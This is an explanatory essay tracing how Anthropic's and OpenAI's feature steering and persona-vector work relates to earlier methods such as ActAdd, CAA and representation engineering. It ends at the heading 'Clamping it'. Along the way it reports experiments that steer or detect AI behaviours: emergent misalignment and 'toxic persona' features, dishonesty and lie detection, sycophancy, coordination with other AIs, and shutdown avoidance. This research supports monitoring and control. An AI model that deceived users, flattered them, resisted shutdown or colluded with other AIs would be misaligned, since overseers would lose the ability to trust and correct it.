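# How far the feature steering and persona vectors of Anthropic and OpenAI rest on outside steering research

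## Steering a language model, and what would count as a debt

Activation steering changes what a language model writes by altering the numbers it computes while it runs, without changing its trained weights or the user's prompt. Several groups published such methods in 2023. Anthropic introduced the idea to a wide public in May 2024, when it let anyone talk to a version of its Claude model that kept bringing up the Golden Gate Bridge. In 2025, both Anthropic and OpenAI published research in which steering was central. The two companies may have built on the earlier methods or developed their own. Most of the evidence is in the papers themselves, including their dates and author lists.

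### Activations and directions

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. The weights, billions of numbers set during training, determine the calculation each layer performs and stay the same in every conversation. The numbers these calculations produce for a particular text are called activations, and they differ from token to token.

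Nearly all current language models are transformers, whose layers communicate through the residual stream. At each token position the model keeps a running vector, often several thousand numbers long. Every layer reads that vector and adds its own output to it, so halfway through the model the vector holds the accumulated work of all the earlier layers. This makes it a convenient place to examine what the model has computed so far and to intervene.

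A list of several thousand numbers is also a point in a space with several thousand dimensions, and one can move that point in any direction. Many researchers suppose that meaningful concepts correspond to such directions, an idea known as the linear representation hypothesis. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, trace the evidence back to older work on word vectors, where subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the one for "woman" gives a result near "queen". Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, saw something similar inside a chat model. They gave Meta's Llama 2 7B Chat multiple-choice questions with answers that either did or did not show a behaviour such as refusing a request, and plotted the activations in two dimensions. The two kinds of answer were not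 clearly separated at layer 9, but they separated at layer 10.

The simplest way to find a direction is to take a difference of means. A researcher collects activations on examples that show a trait and on examples that do not, averages each group, and subtracts:

$$v = \bar{a}_{\text{with}} - \bar{a}_{\text{without}}$$

Whatever the two groups have in common cancels out, and what remains should point from the absence of the trait towards its presence. The researcher can then measure how far a new activation lies along $v$, which is a way of monitoring the model, or can steer by adding a multiple of $v$ to the residual stream $x$ at some layer:

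$$x' = x + \alpha v$$

A positive $\alpha$ pushes the model towards the trait and a negative one pushes it away. A vector $v$ used this way is called a steering vector. If adding the vector reliably changes what the model writes, the direction has a causal role in the model's behaviour. The plots cannot show this, because two groups of activations may separate cleanly along a direction that plays no part in that behaviour.

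### How steering differs from prompting and fine-tuning

Prompting changes the input. An operator writes instructions into a system prompt, the text that precedes a conversation, and the model processes them like any other text. Fine-tuning changes the weights through further training. Steering changes neither the input nor the weights, and its effect ends when the researcher stops adding the vector. The survey *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2025) also distinguishes steering from approaches that modify a model's inputs.

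The methods can also work together. Panickssery and colleagues tested a larger Llama 2 model on questions about corrigibility, the willingness to let developers change the model. Without intervention, the model gave the corrigible answer an average probability of 0.57. A system prompt asking for the behaviour raised this to 0.79, a steering vector alone to 0.83, and the two together to 0.93. The gain did not extend to sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, where the same procedure slightly lowered the score instead of raising it, from 0.63 to 0.60.

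Steering also takes little compute. Panickssery and colleagues needed ten minutes on two graphics processors to fine-tune the 7-billion-parameter model on 1,000 examples, but less than five minutes on one processor to compute a steering vector, because computing the vector requires running the model but not training it. When the multiplier $\alpha$ grew too large, both human readers and GPT-4, which the researchers used as a grader, found that the quality of the text fell.

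### Sparse autoencoders and features

Computing a difference of means requires choosing the concept first. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead produces a very long list of directions, and people then work out what each one represents.

Such a list is useful because individual neurons are hard to interpret. Bricken and colleagues describe a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. They suspect the cause is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neurons. If so, the combinations are the interpretable units. Anthropic's announcement of *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023) calls these combinations features, and describes them as patterns of neuron activations.

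An SAE is a small network with two layers that researchers train on a large stock of activations from the model they want to study. Its first layer, the encoder, turns an activation vector $x$ into a much longer list of strengths $f_i(x)$, nearly all of them zero. The second layer, the decoder, multiplies each strength by a direction $d_i$ and adds up the results, plus a constant $b$, to rebuild the original:

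$$x \approx \hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Training minimises two quantities at once, the error of the reconstruction and the total strength of the features in use:

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\, \lVert d_i \rVert$$

The second term penalizes every active feature, so the network learns to represent each token with few of them; $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. A feature is one of these learned directions together with its strength on a given token, and $d_i$ is its decoder vector. OpenAI's researchers usually say "latent" where Anthropic's say "feature".

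Bricken and colleagues extracted up to 131,072 features from a single-layer model with 512 neurons. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) moved to Claude 3 Sonnet, then a commercial Anthropic model, and trained SAEs with roughly 1, 4 and 34 million features on the residual stream at its middle layer. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and the reconstruction accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations.

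The SAE features give an incomplete picture of the model. About 65% of the features in the largest SAE never fired across a sample of ten million tokens, and although Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, the researchers found features for only about 60% of them. The feature labels are also human interpretations. The researchers named one feature "Golden Gate Bridge" because its strongest activations were almost all references to the bridge, but it also fired weakly on other San Francisco landmarks.

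A decoder vector and a difference of means are both directions in activation space, and a researcher can steer a model by pushing its activations along either. Feature steering is doing this with an SAE feature, for instance by clamping it, which means fixing its strength at a chosen value whatever the input. A laboratory's method for finding directions and its method for steering with them could therefore have different origins.

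### The laboratories' work and the earlier methods

Templeton and colleagues found that strengthening the Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet changed its answers. Anthropic then put the altered model online for 24 hours as Golden Gate Claude. When asked how to spend ten dollars, it recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll.

OpenAI has applied steering to emergent misalignment, the broad harmful behaviour that can appear after a model is trained on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) used an SAE to compare GPT-4o's activations before and after such training, a technique called model diffing. They found "misaligned persona" features, including one for a "toxic persona". Steering towards the toxic persona feature made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and steering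 away from it suppressed misalignment in the retrained models.

Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) describes an automatic procedure that takes the name and description of a character trait, such as "evil" or "sycophancy", and produces a direction that tracks it. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) defines that direction as a difference in means between two groups of responses. The paper's experiments used two openly available models, Qwen 2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The researchers used the vectors to monitor a model's character, to change it, and to identify training data likely to make it worse.

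Anthropic's and OpenAI's steering work may owe a debt to three earlier methods. Activation addition (ActAdd), by Alexander Turner and others, steers with the difference between a model's activations on two contrasting prompts. *Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023) sets out a whole programme, RepE, for both reading concepts from a model's activations and controlling them. Contrastive activation addition (CAA), by Panickssery and colleagues, averages the difference in activations over many contrasting pairs.

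| First public | Work | What it put forward |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | ActAdd | Steering with one pair of contrasting prompts |
| October 2023 | RepE, by Zou and colleagues | Reading and controlling concepts through directions |
| 4 October 2023 | *Towards Monosemanticity*, by Bricken and colleagues | SAE features in a one-layer model |
| December 2023 | CAA, by Panickssery and colleagues | Steering with an average over many pairs |
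| 21 May 2024 | *Scaling Monosemanticity*, by Templeton and colleagues | SAE features and feature steering in Claude 3 Sonnet |
| June 2025 | *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, by Wang and colleagues | SAE features that control misalignment in GPT-4o |
| 1 August 2025 | *Persona vectors*, announced by Anthropic | Automatic extraction of directions for character traits |

ActAdd began as a series of blog posts before it became a paper. The table uses the month that vgel.me's *Representation Engineering Mistral-7B an Acid Trip* gives for the steering work on GPT-2-XL, an older OpenAI model. Later papers cite ActAdd under either 2023 or 2024. The December 2023 version of CAA is the same work as the conference version by Rimsky, Gabrieli and colleagues, published in August 2024. The first author, Nina Panickssery, appears in the conference version under the name Rimsky.

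By the time of Golden Gate Claude, ActAdd had been public for about a year and CAA for about five months, so borrowing was possible in all three of the laboratories' projects, but the order of publication does not show that any took place. *Towards Monosemanticity* and RepE appeared in the same month, too close together for either to have been based on the published version of the other, and Anthropic's work on SAEs was public before CAA.

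### Three tests of a debt

Citations are the easiest evidence to collect. A citation proves that the authors knew of a work by the time they finished writing, but not that they used it. How much more it shows depends on where it appears. In the introduction to their paper, Panickssery and colleagues cite six works in a row as examples of the general approach; such a list may be a courtesy to the field or a response to a reviewer's request. Further on they acknowledge a debt, writing that their technique "is similar to Activation Addition" and explaining that they changed the number of contrasting pairs and the token positions at which they add the vector. A missing citation is harder to interpret, because company announcements for the general public seldom cite anybody. Anthropic's post on Golden Gate Claude cites no outside research, although the paper behind it has a passage on earlier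 steering work.

A second test compares procedures step by step: how the researchers obtained the direction, at which layer and tokens they applied it, and whether they added a vector or fixed a value. A close match is strong evidence of borrowing if the choice is unusual, but means little if it is as simple as subtracting one average from another. Panickssery and colleagues note that another group had used the same subtraction to make a model more truthful, and that Zou and colleagues had also tested it.

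Two groups can discover the same method independently and still draw on the same earlier work. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, by Cunningham and others outside Anthropic, appeared in September 2023, weeks before Bricken and colleagues published *Towards Monosemanticity*, and used essentially the same tool, sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Bricken and colleagues acknowledge that outside researchers had investigated SAEs independently, but add that those researchers were responding to an earlier Anthropic paper on superposition. Both groups also refer to an earlier report by Sharkey and colleagues. Steering has common sources too, and Templeton and colleagues trace it back to vector arithmetic in earlier generative networks (GANs and VAEs).

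The remaining test is authorship. If someone who developed an outside method is later an author of a laboratory's paper, they could easily have brought the method with them, whether or not the paper cites it. But their contribution may only have been to build the software, write up an unrelated experiment or advise on a draft. Contribution statements help where they exist; the one in *Scaling Monosemanticity* names the people who built the steering interface and who led the steering experiments.

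For this test, a group counts as outside if the laboratory in question did not employ its researchers when they did the work, so their current employer can be misleading. The CAA paper is hard to classify because some of its authors list Anthropic as their affiliation.

None of the tests detects influence that came through conversation or through a blog post that somebody read and forgot. They are most informative in combination, because a citation at the exact step where two procedures agree is much better evidence of a debt than either the citation or the agreement alone.

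There are three possible answers. The laboratories may have developed steering independently, through their own interpretability research, and acknowledged the outside methods as parallel work they did not need. They may have inherited it, taking over a method that others had already published and mainly adding larger models, automation and new uses. Or they may have combined the two, joining their own directions or tools to an outside steering step, or the reverse, in proportions that may differ between projects.

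## Activation addition, contrastive activation addition and representation engineering

Before 2023, researchers had already changed a network's output by adding a vector to its internal state, in image generators by 2016 and in a language model by 2022. Anyone at Anthropic or OpenAI could have read that work, so if the two labs relied on ActAdd, CAA or RepE, it has to be for something those methods introduced.

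### Steering before 2023

Image generators of the mid-2010s drew a picture from a latent vector, a list of numbers that represents the whole image. *Deep Feature Consistent Variational Autoencoder* (2016) describes how to change one attribute of a face. The researchers encoded photographs of people with and without eyeglasses, averaged the latent vectors of each group and subtracted one average from the other. They computed a smiling vector the same way. When they added growing multiples of it to the latent vector of an unsmiling man, the picture changed smoothly until he was smiling. Their formula, $z + \alpha z_{\text{smiling}}$, is the steering equation given earlier, with an image's latent vector in place of the residual stream.

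In *Sampling Generative Networks* (2016), Tom White used a method from Larsen and others to compute a "smile vector" by subtracting the average for unsmiling faces from the average for smiling ones. In his photographs, 58% of the people not labeled "male" were smiling, compared with 42% of those labeled "male". The two averages therefore differed in sex as well as expression, which biased his first smile vectors until he balanced the groups. Later steering work faces the same difficulty. A difference of means captures everything that separates the two sets of examples, so the sets must differ in only one respect.

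Language models came next. Sumanth Dathathri and others, in *Plug and Play Language Models* (2019), combined an ordinary language model with a second, smaller model that judges whether a text has some attribute $a$:

$$p(x \mid a) \propto p(x)\, p(a \mid x)$$

The first factor is the language model's probability for the text $x$, and the second is the attribute model's estimate that $x$ has the attribute. To write text that scores well on both, the method computes how to change the language model's activations to raise the attribute model's estimate, moves them slightly in that direction, and repeats. *Plug and Play Counterfactual Text Generation for Model Robustness* (2022) puts the number of these steps at about ten. The language model does not need to be fine-tuned for each new attribute. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), who present ActAdd in *Steering Language Models with Activation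 Engineering*, call this method an early antecedent of their own. However, it has to recompute the change as it generates text, so it does not yield a reusable direction.

Subramani, Suresh and Peters (2022), in *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models*, produced storable vectors, which they called "steering vectors". They froze the weights of the smallest GPT-2, an OpenAI model with 117 million parameters, and looked for a vector that would make it write one particular sentence. They started from random numbers and adjusted the vector by gradient descent, which repeatedly changes it in the direction that makes the target sentence more likely. When they added the finished vector at layer 6 or 7 of 12, the model reproduced the sentence almost perfectly. It scored over 99 out of 100 on BLEU, a measure of word overlap, even when they added the vector only at the first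 step of writing. The score was 34 when they added the vector at the model's input and 7 when they added it at the output.

They then used arithmetic on these vectors to change the sentiment of sentences. They found one vector for each of 100 positive and 100 negative restaurant-style reviews, averaged each group, and subtracted the negative average from the positive one. Adding the result to the vector for "the desserts were very bland" produced "the desserts were very tasty". Changing positive sentences to negative ones gave less fluent text. At one strength, a positive sentence about taste became a string that repeated the word "bitter". The results were comparable with those of systems built specifically to change sentiment, though several other methods did better.

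By 2022, published work on language models already included the name "steering vector", the preference for middle layers and the subtraction of averages. Finding each vector still required an optimisation run, and each one encoded a whole sentence, so producing a vector for a general trait required a second step, averaging the vectors of many sentences.

### Activation addition

ActAdd gets its steering vectors from one subtraction instead of a search. The user writes two short prompts that differ in the property of interest, such as "Love" and "Hate". The software pads the shorter prompt until both have the same number of tokens, runs the model on each, and records the residual stream at one chosen layer. It then subtracts the second record from the first, which gives one difference vector per token position. The user sets the strength with a number $c$, the injection coefficient. When the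 model runs on a new prompt, the software adds $c$ times these vectors to the residual stream at the same layer, starting at the first token.

Take a made-up model whose residual stream holds only three numbers. Suppose that at the chosen layer "Love" gives $h_+$ and "Hate" gives $h_-$:

$$h_+ = (2, 1, 4) \qquad h_- = (2, -2, 3) \qquad h_+ - h_- = (0, 3, 1)$$

The first number is the same for both words, perhaps because it records that each is a short English word, so it cancels in the subtraction. With $c = 5$ the vector to add is $(0, 15, 5)$. If the new prompt is "I hate you because", and the activation at "I" is $(1, -3, 4)$, steering turns it into $(1, 12, 9)$. Every later layer computes from the changed numbers. The change also affects later tokens, because a transformer's attention mechanism moves information from earlier positions to later ones. When Turner and colleagues steered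 with Love minus Hate on this prompt, the model continued, "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever."

These are large interventions. At the strength the researchers used, the vector for "Anger" minus "Calm" was nearly ten times as long as the model's normal activations, and they estimate that it determined around 90% of the residual stream at the positions it touched. The vector's direction evidently matters as well as its size. Random vectors scaled to the same length changed the output but left it roughly as coherent as before, and nothing in the results suggests that they pushed it towards any subject.

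Most of the experiments used GPT-2-XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model that was four years old in 2023. The best-known experiment steered the model towards weddings, using the prompt "weddings", a blank prompt for contrast and a coefficient of 1. The researchers added the resulting vector at each layer in turn and counted how many completions contained a wedding-related word. The effect was present at the first layer, peaked at layer 6 and then declined. At layer 6, more than 90% of completions contained such a word, compared with about 2% without steering.

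That figure slightly overstates how well the method works, because a completion counts if it mentions a bride even once, and the researchers say they originally picked their demonstration prompt, "I went up to my friend and said", to give the model an opportunity to bring up weddings. In a broader test, they made vectors from single words for a range of topics, generated 100 completions for each and asked GPT-3.5 whether the text was about the topic. Relevance rose by 5 to 20%, but it did not rise appreciably for "art".

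Turner and colleagues tested whether adding a "weddings" vector has the same effect as putting the word in the prompt. They used perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts a given text. Steering lowered perplexity on wedding-related sentences to 0.875 times its usual value and left it almost unchanged, at 0.994, on unrelated ones. Putting the word "weddings" in front of each sentence helped about as much on the related text (0.890) but raised perplexity on the unrelated text to 1.132, so the vector's effect differs from that of the word alone.

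The October 2024 version of the paper added tests on two Meta models, OPT (6.7 billion parameters) and Llama 3 (8 billion). For toxicity, the models continued 1,000 prompts from a standard set, and an automatic scorer rated the results. For sentiment, they continued film reviews, and the score was the share of continuations with the opposite sentiment to the review. Both tests used Love minus Hate or its reverse as the steering vector.

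| Measure | OPT, unsteered | OPT with ActAdd | Llama 3, unsteered | Llama 3 with ActAdd |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity (lower is better) | 0.134 | 0.112 | 0.114 | 0.108 |
| Negative review to positive text | 0.445 | 0.564 | 0.417 | 0.669 |
| Positive review to negative text | 0.175 | 0.432 | 0.138 | 0.268 |

Steering moved every score in the intended direction, but the sentiment vectors made the text between 1.5 and 3 times less fluent by the researchers' measure. They claimed the best result then known for turning negative text positive, but the comparison is between different models. Their score of 0.669 comes from Llama 3, while the strongest rival, PREADD, scored 0.624 on the older OPT. On OPT, ActAdd reached only 0.564, although its text was far more fluent than PREADD's. At turning positive text negative, PREADD and another method, FUDGE, both scored higher than ActAdd.

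ActAdd was useful mostly because it was convenient. It needs no gradient descent, no classifier and no labelled dataset beyond the pair of prompts, and the researchers found most of their example pairs within minutes. But the user has to choose the layer and the strength. Adding "Love" without subtracting "Hate" had no noticeable effect on the prompt they tried. Several vectors, including the one for anger, did not carry over to Llama 1, an earlier Meta model with 13 billion parameters.

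### Inference-time intervention

Within about a month of the first ActAdd post, a Harvard group published a similar method in *Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023). They aimed to make models more truthful, as measured by TruthfulQA, a benchmark of 817 questions written to elicit common misconceptions. They intervened only on attention heads, the small units in each layer that move information between token positions, rather than on the whole residual stream.

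They first ran LLaMA 7B on questions paired with true and false answers and recorded each attention head's activations at the last token. For each head they trained a probe, a simple classifier that tries to tell true answers from false ones using only that head's activations. Many probes did no better than chance, but a significant share did well, and the best reached 83.3% accuracy. The researchers then chose the 48 best heads and shifted each one's activations along its own "truthful" direction for every new token the model wrote.

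"Inference-Time Intervention" compared several candidate directions for steering a model toward truthful answers. The score multiplied truthfulness by informativeness, so a model could not score well by always answering "I have no comment". LLaMA 7B scored 30.5% without intervention, 31.2% with a random direction and 34.8% with the direction the probe had learned. The simplest method, which used the difference between the average true and average false activations, scored highest at 42.3%.

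On Alpaca, a version of LLaMA fine-tuned to follow instructions, the method raised the score from 32.5% to 65.1%. When each method could use only 5% of the questions, putting worked examples in LLaMA 7B's prompt scored 49.5%, compared with 43.5% for the intervention and 51.4% for both together. Directions found on TruthfulQA also slightly improved scores on three other question sets.

Turner and colleagues write that Li and colleagues developed their method independently, though Li and colleagues cite the ActAdd group's 2023 blog post as an example of earlier work with steering vectors. Both can be true, because researchers often finish a method before they finish reading related work for the paper. Both papers also cite *Plug and Play Language Models* and Subramani and colleagues, an obvious common source for the overlap. If Turner and colleagues are right, Li and colleagues cited the post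 and had a closely matching method without having borrowed from it.

### Contrastive activation addition

CAA keeps ActAdd's addition and changes how one obtains the vector. The examples are multiple-choice questions. One of them tells the model that its developers would like it to use more slang and asks whether it consents, with (A) for yes and (B) for no. Panickssery and colleagues made two copies of each question, one ending in the letter of the answer that shows the behaviour and one ending in the letter of the opposite answer. They ran the model on both, took the residual stream at the letter, and subtracted. Then they averaged over the whole dataset $\mathcal{D}$:

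$$v = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|} \sum_{(p,\, c_p,\, c_n) \in \mathcal{D}} \left[ a_L(p, c_p) - a_L(p, c_n) \right]$$

Here $p$ is the question, $c_p$ and $c_n$ are the two letters, and $a_L$ is the activation at layer $L$.

Because the two copies differ in a single token, very little else can enter the vector, which solves White's problem with the smiling faces. A single pair still contains the difference between the letters themselves, but averaging over many pairs can remove it. Suppose the first number in the three-number model records the letter. A question whose matching answer is A might give a difference of $(1, 3, 1)$, and one whose matching answer is B might give $(-1, 3, 1)$. Their average is $(0, 3, 1)$, so the letter difference cancels out. ActAdd uses only one pair of prompts, so it can't remove such differences by averaging.

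The researchers used between 290 and 1,000 pairs per behaviour, mostly from a set of test questions that Anthropic had published. ActAdd adds its differences at the start of the prompt, whereas CAA adds the same vector at every token after the user's prompt, so the steering continues for as long as the model writes.

They tried every layer and found that steering worked best at layer 13 and its neighbours in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat model, and usually at layer 14 or 15 in the 13-billion-parameter one. They tested seven behaviours on 50 held-out questions each. The scores below are the average probability the larger model gave to the answer showing the behaviour, with the vector added or subtracted once at layer 13.

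| Behaviour | Vector subtracted | No steering | Vector added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination with other AIs | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.39 |
| Corrigibility | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.83 |
| Hallucination | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.78 |
| Myopic reward (preferring a small reward now) | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.66 |
| Survival instinct | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.63 |
| Sycophancy | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Refusal | 0.56 | 0.78 | 0.86 |

Six of the seven rows change in the expected direction. The label "survival instinct" is misleading, however, because the paper's system prompts and grading instructions treat comfort with being shut down as the positive end of the scale. Sycophancy fell whichever way the researchers steered, in the smaller model too. This is hard to reconcile with their statement that CAA consistently steers the multiple-choice results for all the behaviours.

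The pattern was different in the smaller model's open-ended answers, which GPT-4 graded on a ten-point scale. Here sycophancy did change, rising from 0.58 to 1.26 when the researchers added the vector and falling to 0.26 when they subtracted it. Corrigibility rose from 2.82 to 4.70. Refusal stayed close to 4.62 whether they added or subtracted its vector, at least at this strength. A vector's effect in one test format therefore poorly predicted its effect in another.

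One example in the paper uses a question about the filling of Mexican tacos made from the pages of old books. Adding the hallucination vector led the model to describe "book tacos" filled with shredded meat, while subtracting it led the model to reject the premise.

Steering did only modest damage to general knowledge. On a sample of questions from 57 subjects, the 13-billion-parameter model gave the correct answer an average probability of 0.63 without steering, and between 0.57 and 0.65 with the various vectors added or subtracted.

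They also used the vectors to detect behaviours. When they compared the refusal vector with the activations at each token of an answer, the activations aligned with it at phrases such as "I cannot help" and pointed the other way at words about carrying out the harmful request. The same direction could therefore both locate a behaviour and produce it. Vectors computed on the base model, before its training as a chat assistant, still steered the chat version, especially between layers 10 and 15.

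Li and colleagues had used the subtraction of averages in June, before CAA did. Panickssery and colleagues added the tightly matched answer format, the continuous push after the prompt, and a systematic test on chat models already trained for safety, which compared CAA with prompting and fine-tuning. They criticised ActAdd for working inconsistently across behaviours and for having been tried only on GPT-2-XL, although Turner and colleagues also report repeating their experiments on Llama 1 and on GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. Others soon treated CAA as a standard method. *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms* (2025), for example, applies it to all three sizes of Llama 2, up to 70 billion parameters. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) points out that CAA's formula adds the same amount however strongly the model already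 shows the behaviour, so the result varies with the context.

### Representation engineering

Zou and colleagues had broader ambitions than either of the other groups. They contrasted their approach with mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a network from the bottom up through its neurons and their connections. They proposed to start with high-level concepts, such as honesty or power, and look for the patterns of activity across the whole network that correspond to them. The survey *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025) keeps their division of the subject into reading and control.

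Their reading method, linear artificial tomography (LAT), is named by analogy with a brain scan. First they design inputs that bring the concept out. For a concept such as truthfulness, they use a template that prompts the model to consider how truthful a statement is. For a behaviour such as honesty, they put the same question and answer after each of two instructions, one to be honest and one to be dishonest, and record the activations at every token of the answer. They then pair the recordings and subtract one from the other.

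To get a single direction from these differences, they normally use principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the line along which a set of vectors varies most. For behaviours, they first reverse the sign of every other difference so that the vectors spread out in both directions along the line they share. PCA finds this line without labels showing which examples are honest, so the researchers use a few labelled examples to determine what each end means. Between 5 and 128 inputs are usually enough. The result is a "reading vector", and its dot product with a new activation measures the concept. In the three-number model, the activation $(1, -3, 4)$ and the direction $(0, 3, 1)$ have a dot product of $-9 + 4 = -5$, which puts the activation on the "Hate" side.

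For control, Zou and colleagues tried three ways of producing the change:

- The reading vector is fixed in advance and pushes every input the same way, as in ActAdd and CAA.
- The contrast vector is different for each input. The software runs the input with both contrasting instructions, subtracts, and uses the difference at once, one layer after another. This takes more than three times the usual computation.
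- Low-rank representation adaptation (LoRRA) trains small add-on matrices so that the model's activations end up where steering would have put them. By the definitions used here this is a kind of fine-tuning with an activation as its target, since it changes the weights.

They also distinguished three operations on an activation $R$ with a vector $v$. One can add or subtract $v$, as ActAdd does. One can amplify whatever is already there by adding $v$ if the dot product is positive and subtracting it if negative. Or one can remove the concept by projection:

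$$R' = R - \frac{R^{\mathsf T} v}{\lVert v \rVert^2}\, v$$

With the same numbers as before, adding $v$ turns $(1, -3, 4)$ into $(1, 0, 5)$. Amplifying turns it into $(1, -6, 3)$, which is further towards "Hate". Projection gives $(1, -1.5, 4.5)$, whose dot product with $v$ is zero, so the activation no longer leans either way. ActAdd and CAA use only addition.

The main results came from a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA. Llama 2 70B Chat got 29.9% of the questions right when it answered in the usual way. When the researchers instead picked the option with the highest reading on the truthfulness direction, accuracy rose to 69.8%. They conclude that larger models often hold the correct answer internally but give another one, which they call dishonesty. A more cautious description is that the activations contain information that the model's normal way of answering does not use.

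Control narrowed the gap. The 13-billion-parameter chat model scored 35.9% without it and 38.8% with a variant of ActAdd that the researchers say worked better than the original. The fixed reading vector raised the score to 42.4%, LoRRA to 47.5%, and the contrast vector to 54.0%, the best result on the benchmark at the time. The two largest gains came from the methods that need more compute, LoRRA and the contrast vector. In the 7-billion model, the reading vector gained only three points and was barely ahead of ActAdd.

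Zou and colleagues compared ways of extracting a direction for utility, meaning how good or bad a situation is. A direction learned by logistic regression, a standard classifier, sorted situations most accurately, but adding or subtracting it hardly changed what the model wrote. PCA did well in every test, and the difference between the two class means did best overall. Li and colleagues had found the same for truthfulness. Any competent group that compared the options for steering might therefore choose the difference of means without copying it.

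The researchers also used reading vectors to monitor models. The honesty direction could tell whether the model was following an instruction to be honest or dishonest, with over 90% accuracy on held-out examples. They turned it into a lie detector that scores every token, but it also reacted when the model merely discussed what would happen if it lied. A similar detector for immorality reacted to the words "use the gun" in a harmless passage.

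The last large test in this group used text-based games that score a player for immoral and power-seeking choices. Using LoRRA to reduce both tendencies lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's immorality score from 100.2 to 93.5 and its power score from 106.2 to 100.0, while its reward in the games barely changed (19.5 before, 19.4 after). Using LoRRA to strengthen them raised both scores and reduced the reward somewhat.

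RepE's novelty was its framework, which joined monitoring and control in one programme, added input-dependent vectors and the training method, and proposed that a direction should count as real only after passing tests of correlation, manipulation, and removal followed by restoration. None of this required a learned dictionary of features. Zou and colleagues credit ActAdd, inference-time intervention and Nina Panickssery's 2023 blog posts on sycophancy and red-teaming, and do not present steering itself as their discovery. Two months after RepE, in the CAA paper, Panickssery and her co-authors described their work as building on it.

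## The case that Golden Gate Claude came from Anthropic's own research

ActAdd, CAA and RepE each begin with a behaviour or concept that a researcher wants to change or measure. Anthropic's interpretability team instead wanted to split a network into parts that people could understand, and it changed the strength of those parts to check its understanding of them. On this account, Golden Gate Claude was one such check, run on a large model and opened to the public, and Anthropic could have built it even if nobody outside the company had published a steering method in 2023.

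### Pinned features in a one-layer model

Anthropic adopted SAEs because of its work on superposition, and steering played no part in the reasoning. Its earlier paper, *Toy Models of Superposition*, proposed either training models that have no superposition or finding the features of ordinary models with dictionary learning, a family of methods that rewrite data as sums of a few items from a long learned list. Bricken and colleagues report problems with both approaches. Single neurons still responded to several unrelated things even in networks where only one neuron fired at a time, and the standard dictionary-learning methods overfitted. SAEs are a weaker form of dictionary learning, but they can handle billions of examples, and because they resemble the model's own layers, they should recover little that the model itself cannot use.

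The team trained its SAEs on eight billion activations from a one-layer transformer and did most of its analysis on an SAE with 4,096 features. One feature responded to Arabic script. Arabic made up 0.13% of the training tokens, but 81% of the tokens that activated this feature and 98% of those that activated it strongly.

A feature could track Arabic text this closely and still have no influence on what the model writes, so the researchers changed its value. When they set it to zero throughout a passage, the model's predictions of Arabic tokens got worse. They also gave the model the numbers from one to ten, which it would normally continue predictably, and let it write with the feature fixed, or "pinned", at the highest value they had observed. The resulting text matched their interpretation of the feature.

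Pinning is another name for feature steering. It is also a good test of a feature, because an SAE is trained only on activations, not on what the model does with them afterwards. If the researchers had misread a feature, or the SAE had only picked up a pattern in the data, nothing in the training would have made the output match their interpretation.

Bricken and colleagues already had larger models in mind. They list the ability to change a network's behaviour predictably by changing feature values among the benefits of a good set of features, and add that in a model with several layers this could mean altering an early layer to influence a later one. Anthropic did this to Claude the following May.

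The one-layer result is a weaker precedent than it looks, though. With no further layers to pass through, a feature acts almost directly on the next token, so pinning the Arabic feature just makes Arabic characters more likely. Steering a deep model towards a subject or a personality is harder, because the later layers have to turn the altered activations into sensible text. The date doesn't settle who had the idea first either, since ActAdd and inference-time intervention were both public by October 2023. The pinning experiment does establish that Anthropic had its own reason to fix feature values and was already doing it before CAA appeared.

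### Finding the bridge

Anthropic next had to find out whether SAEs would work on a commercial model. Templeton and colleagues treated this largely as an engineering problem. They measured how training error fell with more computing power, found a regular relationship, and used it to plan the largest of their three SAEs, which had about 34 million features.

The researchers trained the 2023 SAEs on the neurons of a one-layer model, and the new ones on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet. The residual stream is smaller than a layer of neurons, so training takes less compute, and it should contain features that the model spreads across several layers. They chose the middle of the model because they expected to find abstract concepts there.

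The bridge feature comes from the largest SAE. To find it, the researchers gave the model the phrase "The Golden Gate Bridge" and listed the features most active on the last word. The bridge feature was the most active. The next four responded to the word "bridge" in several languages, to phrases containing "Golden Gate", to the names of particular bridges, and to landmarks such as Machu Picchu. The researchers also tried a photograph of the bridge. Some features are active on almost any picture, so they discarded those that were also active on a photograph of Taylor Swift. The same bridge feature was again the most active, although the SAE had been trained only on text.

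They then checked the label against a larger sample. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus rated how well the surrounding text fitted the description for about 1,000 of the feature's activations. Where the feature was strongly active, the text always fitted well. The researchers also fed in the opening sentence of Wikipedia's article on the bridge in several languages, including Russian and Greek, and the bridge feature had the highest average activation in every one. They could not rigorously measure how often the feature fails to activate on text about the bridge, because that requires an unbiased sample of such text.

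### Clamping it

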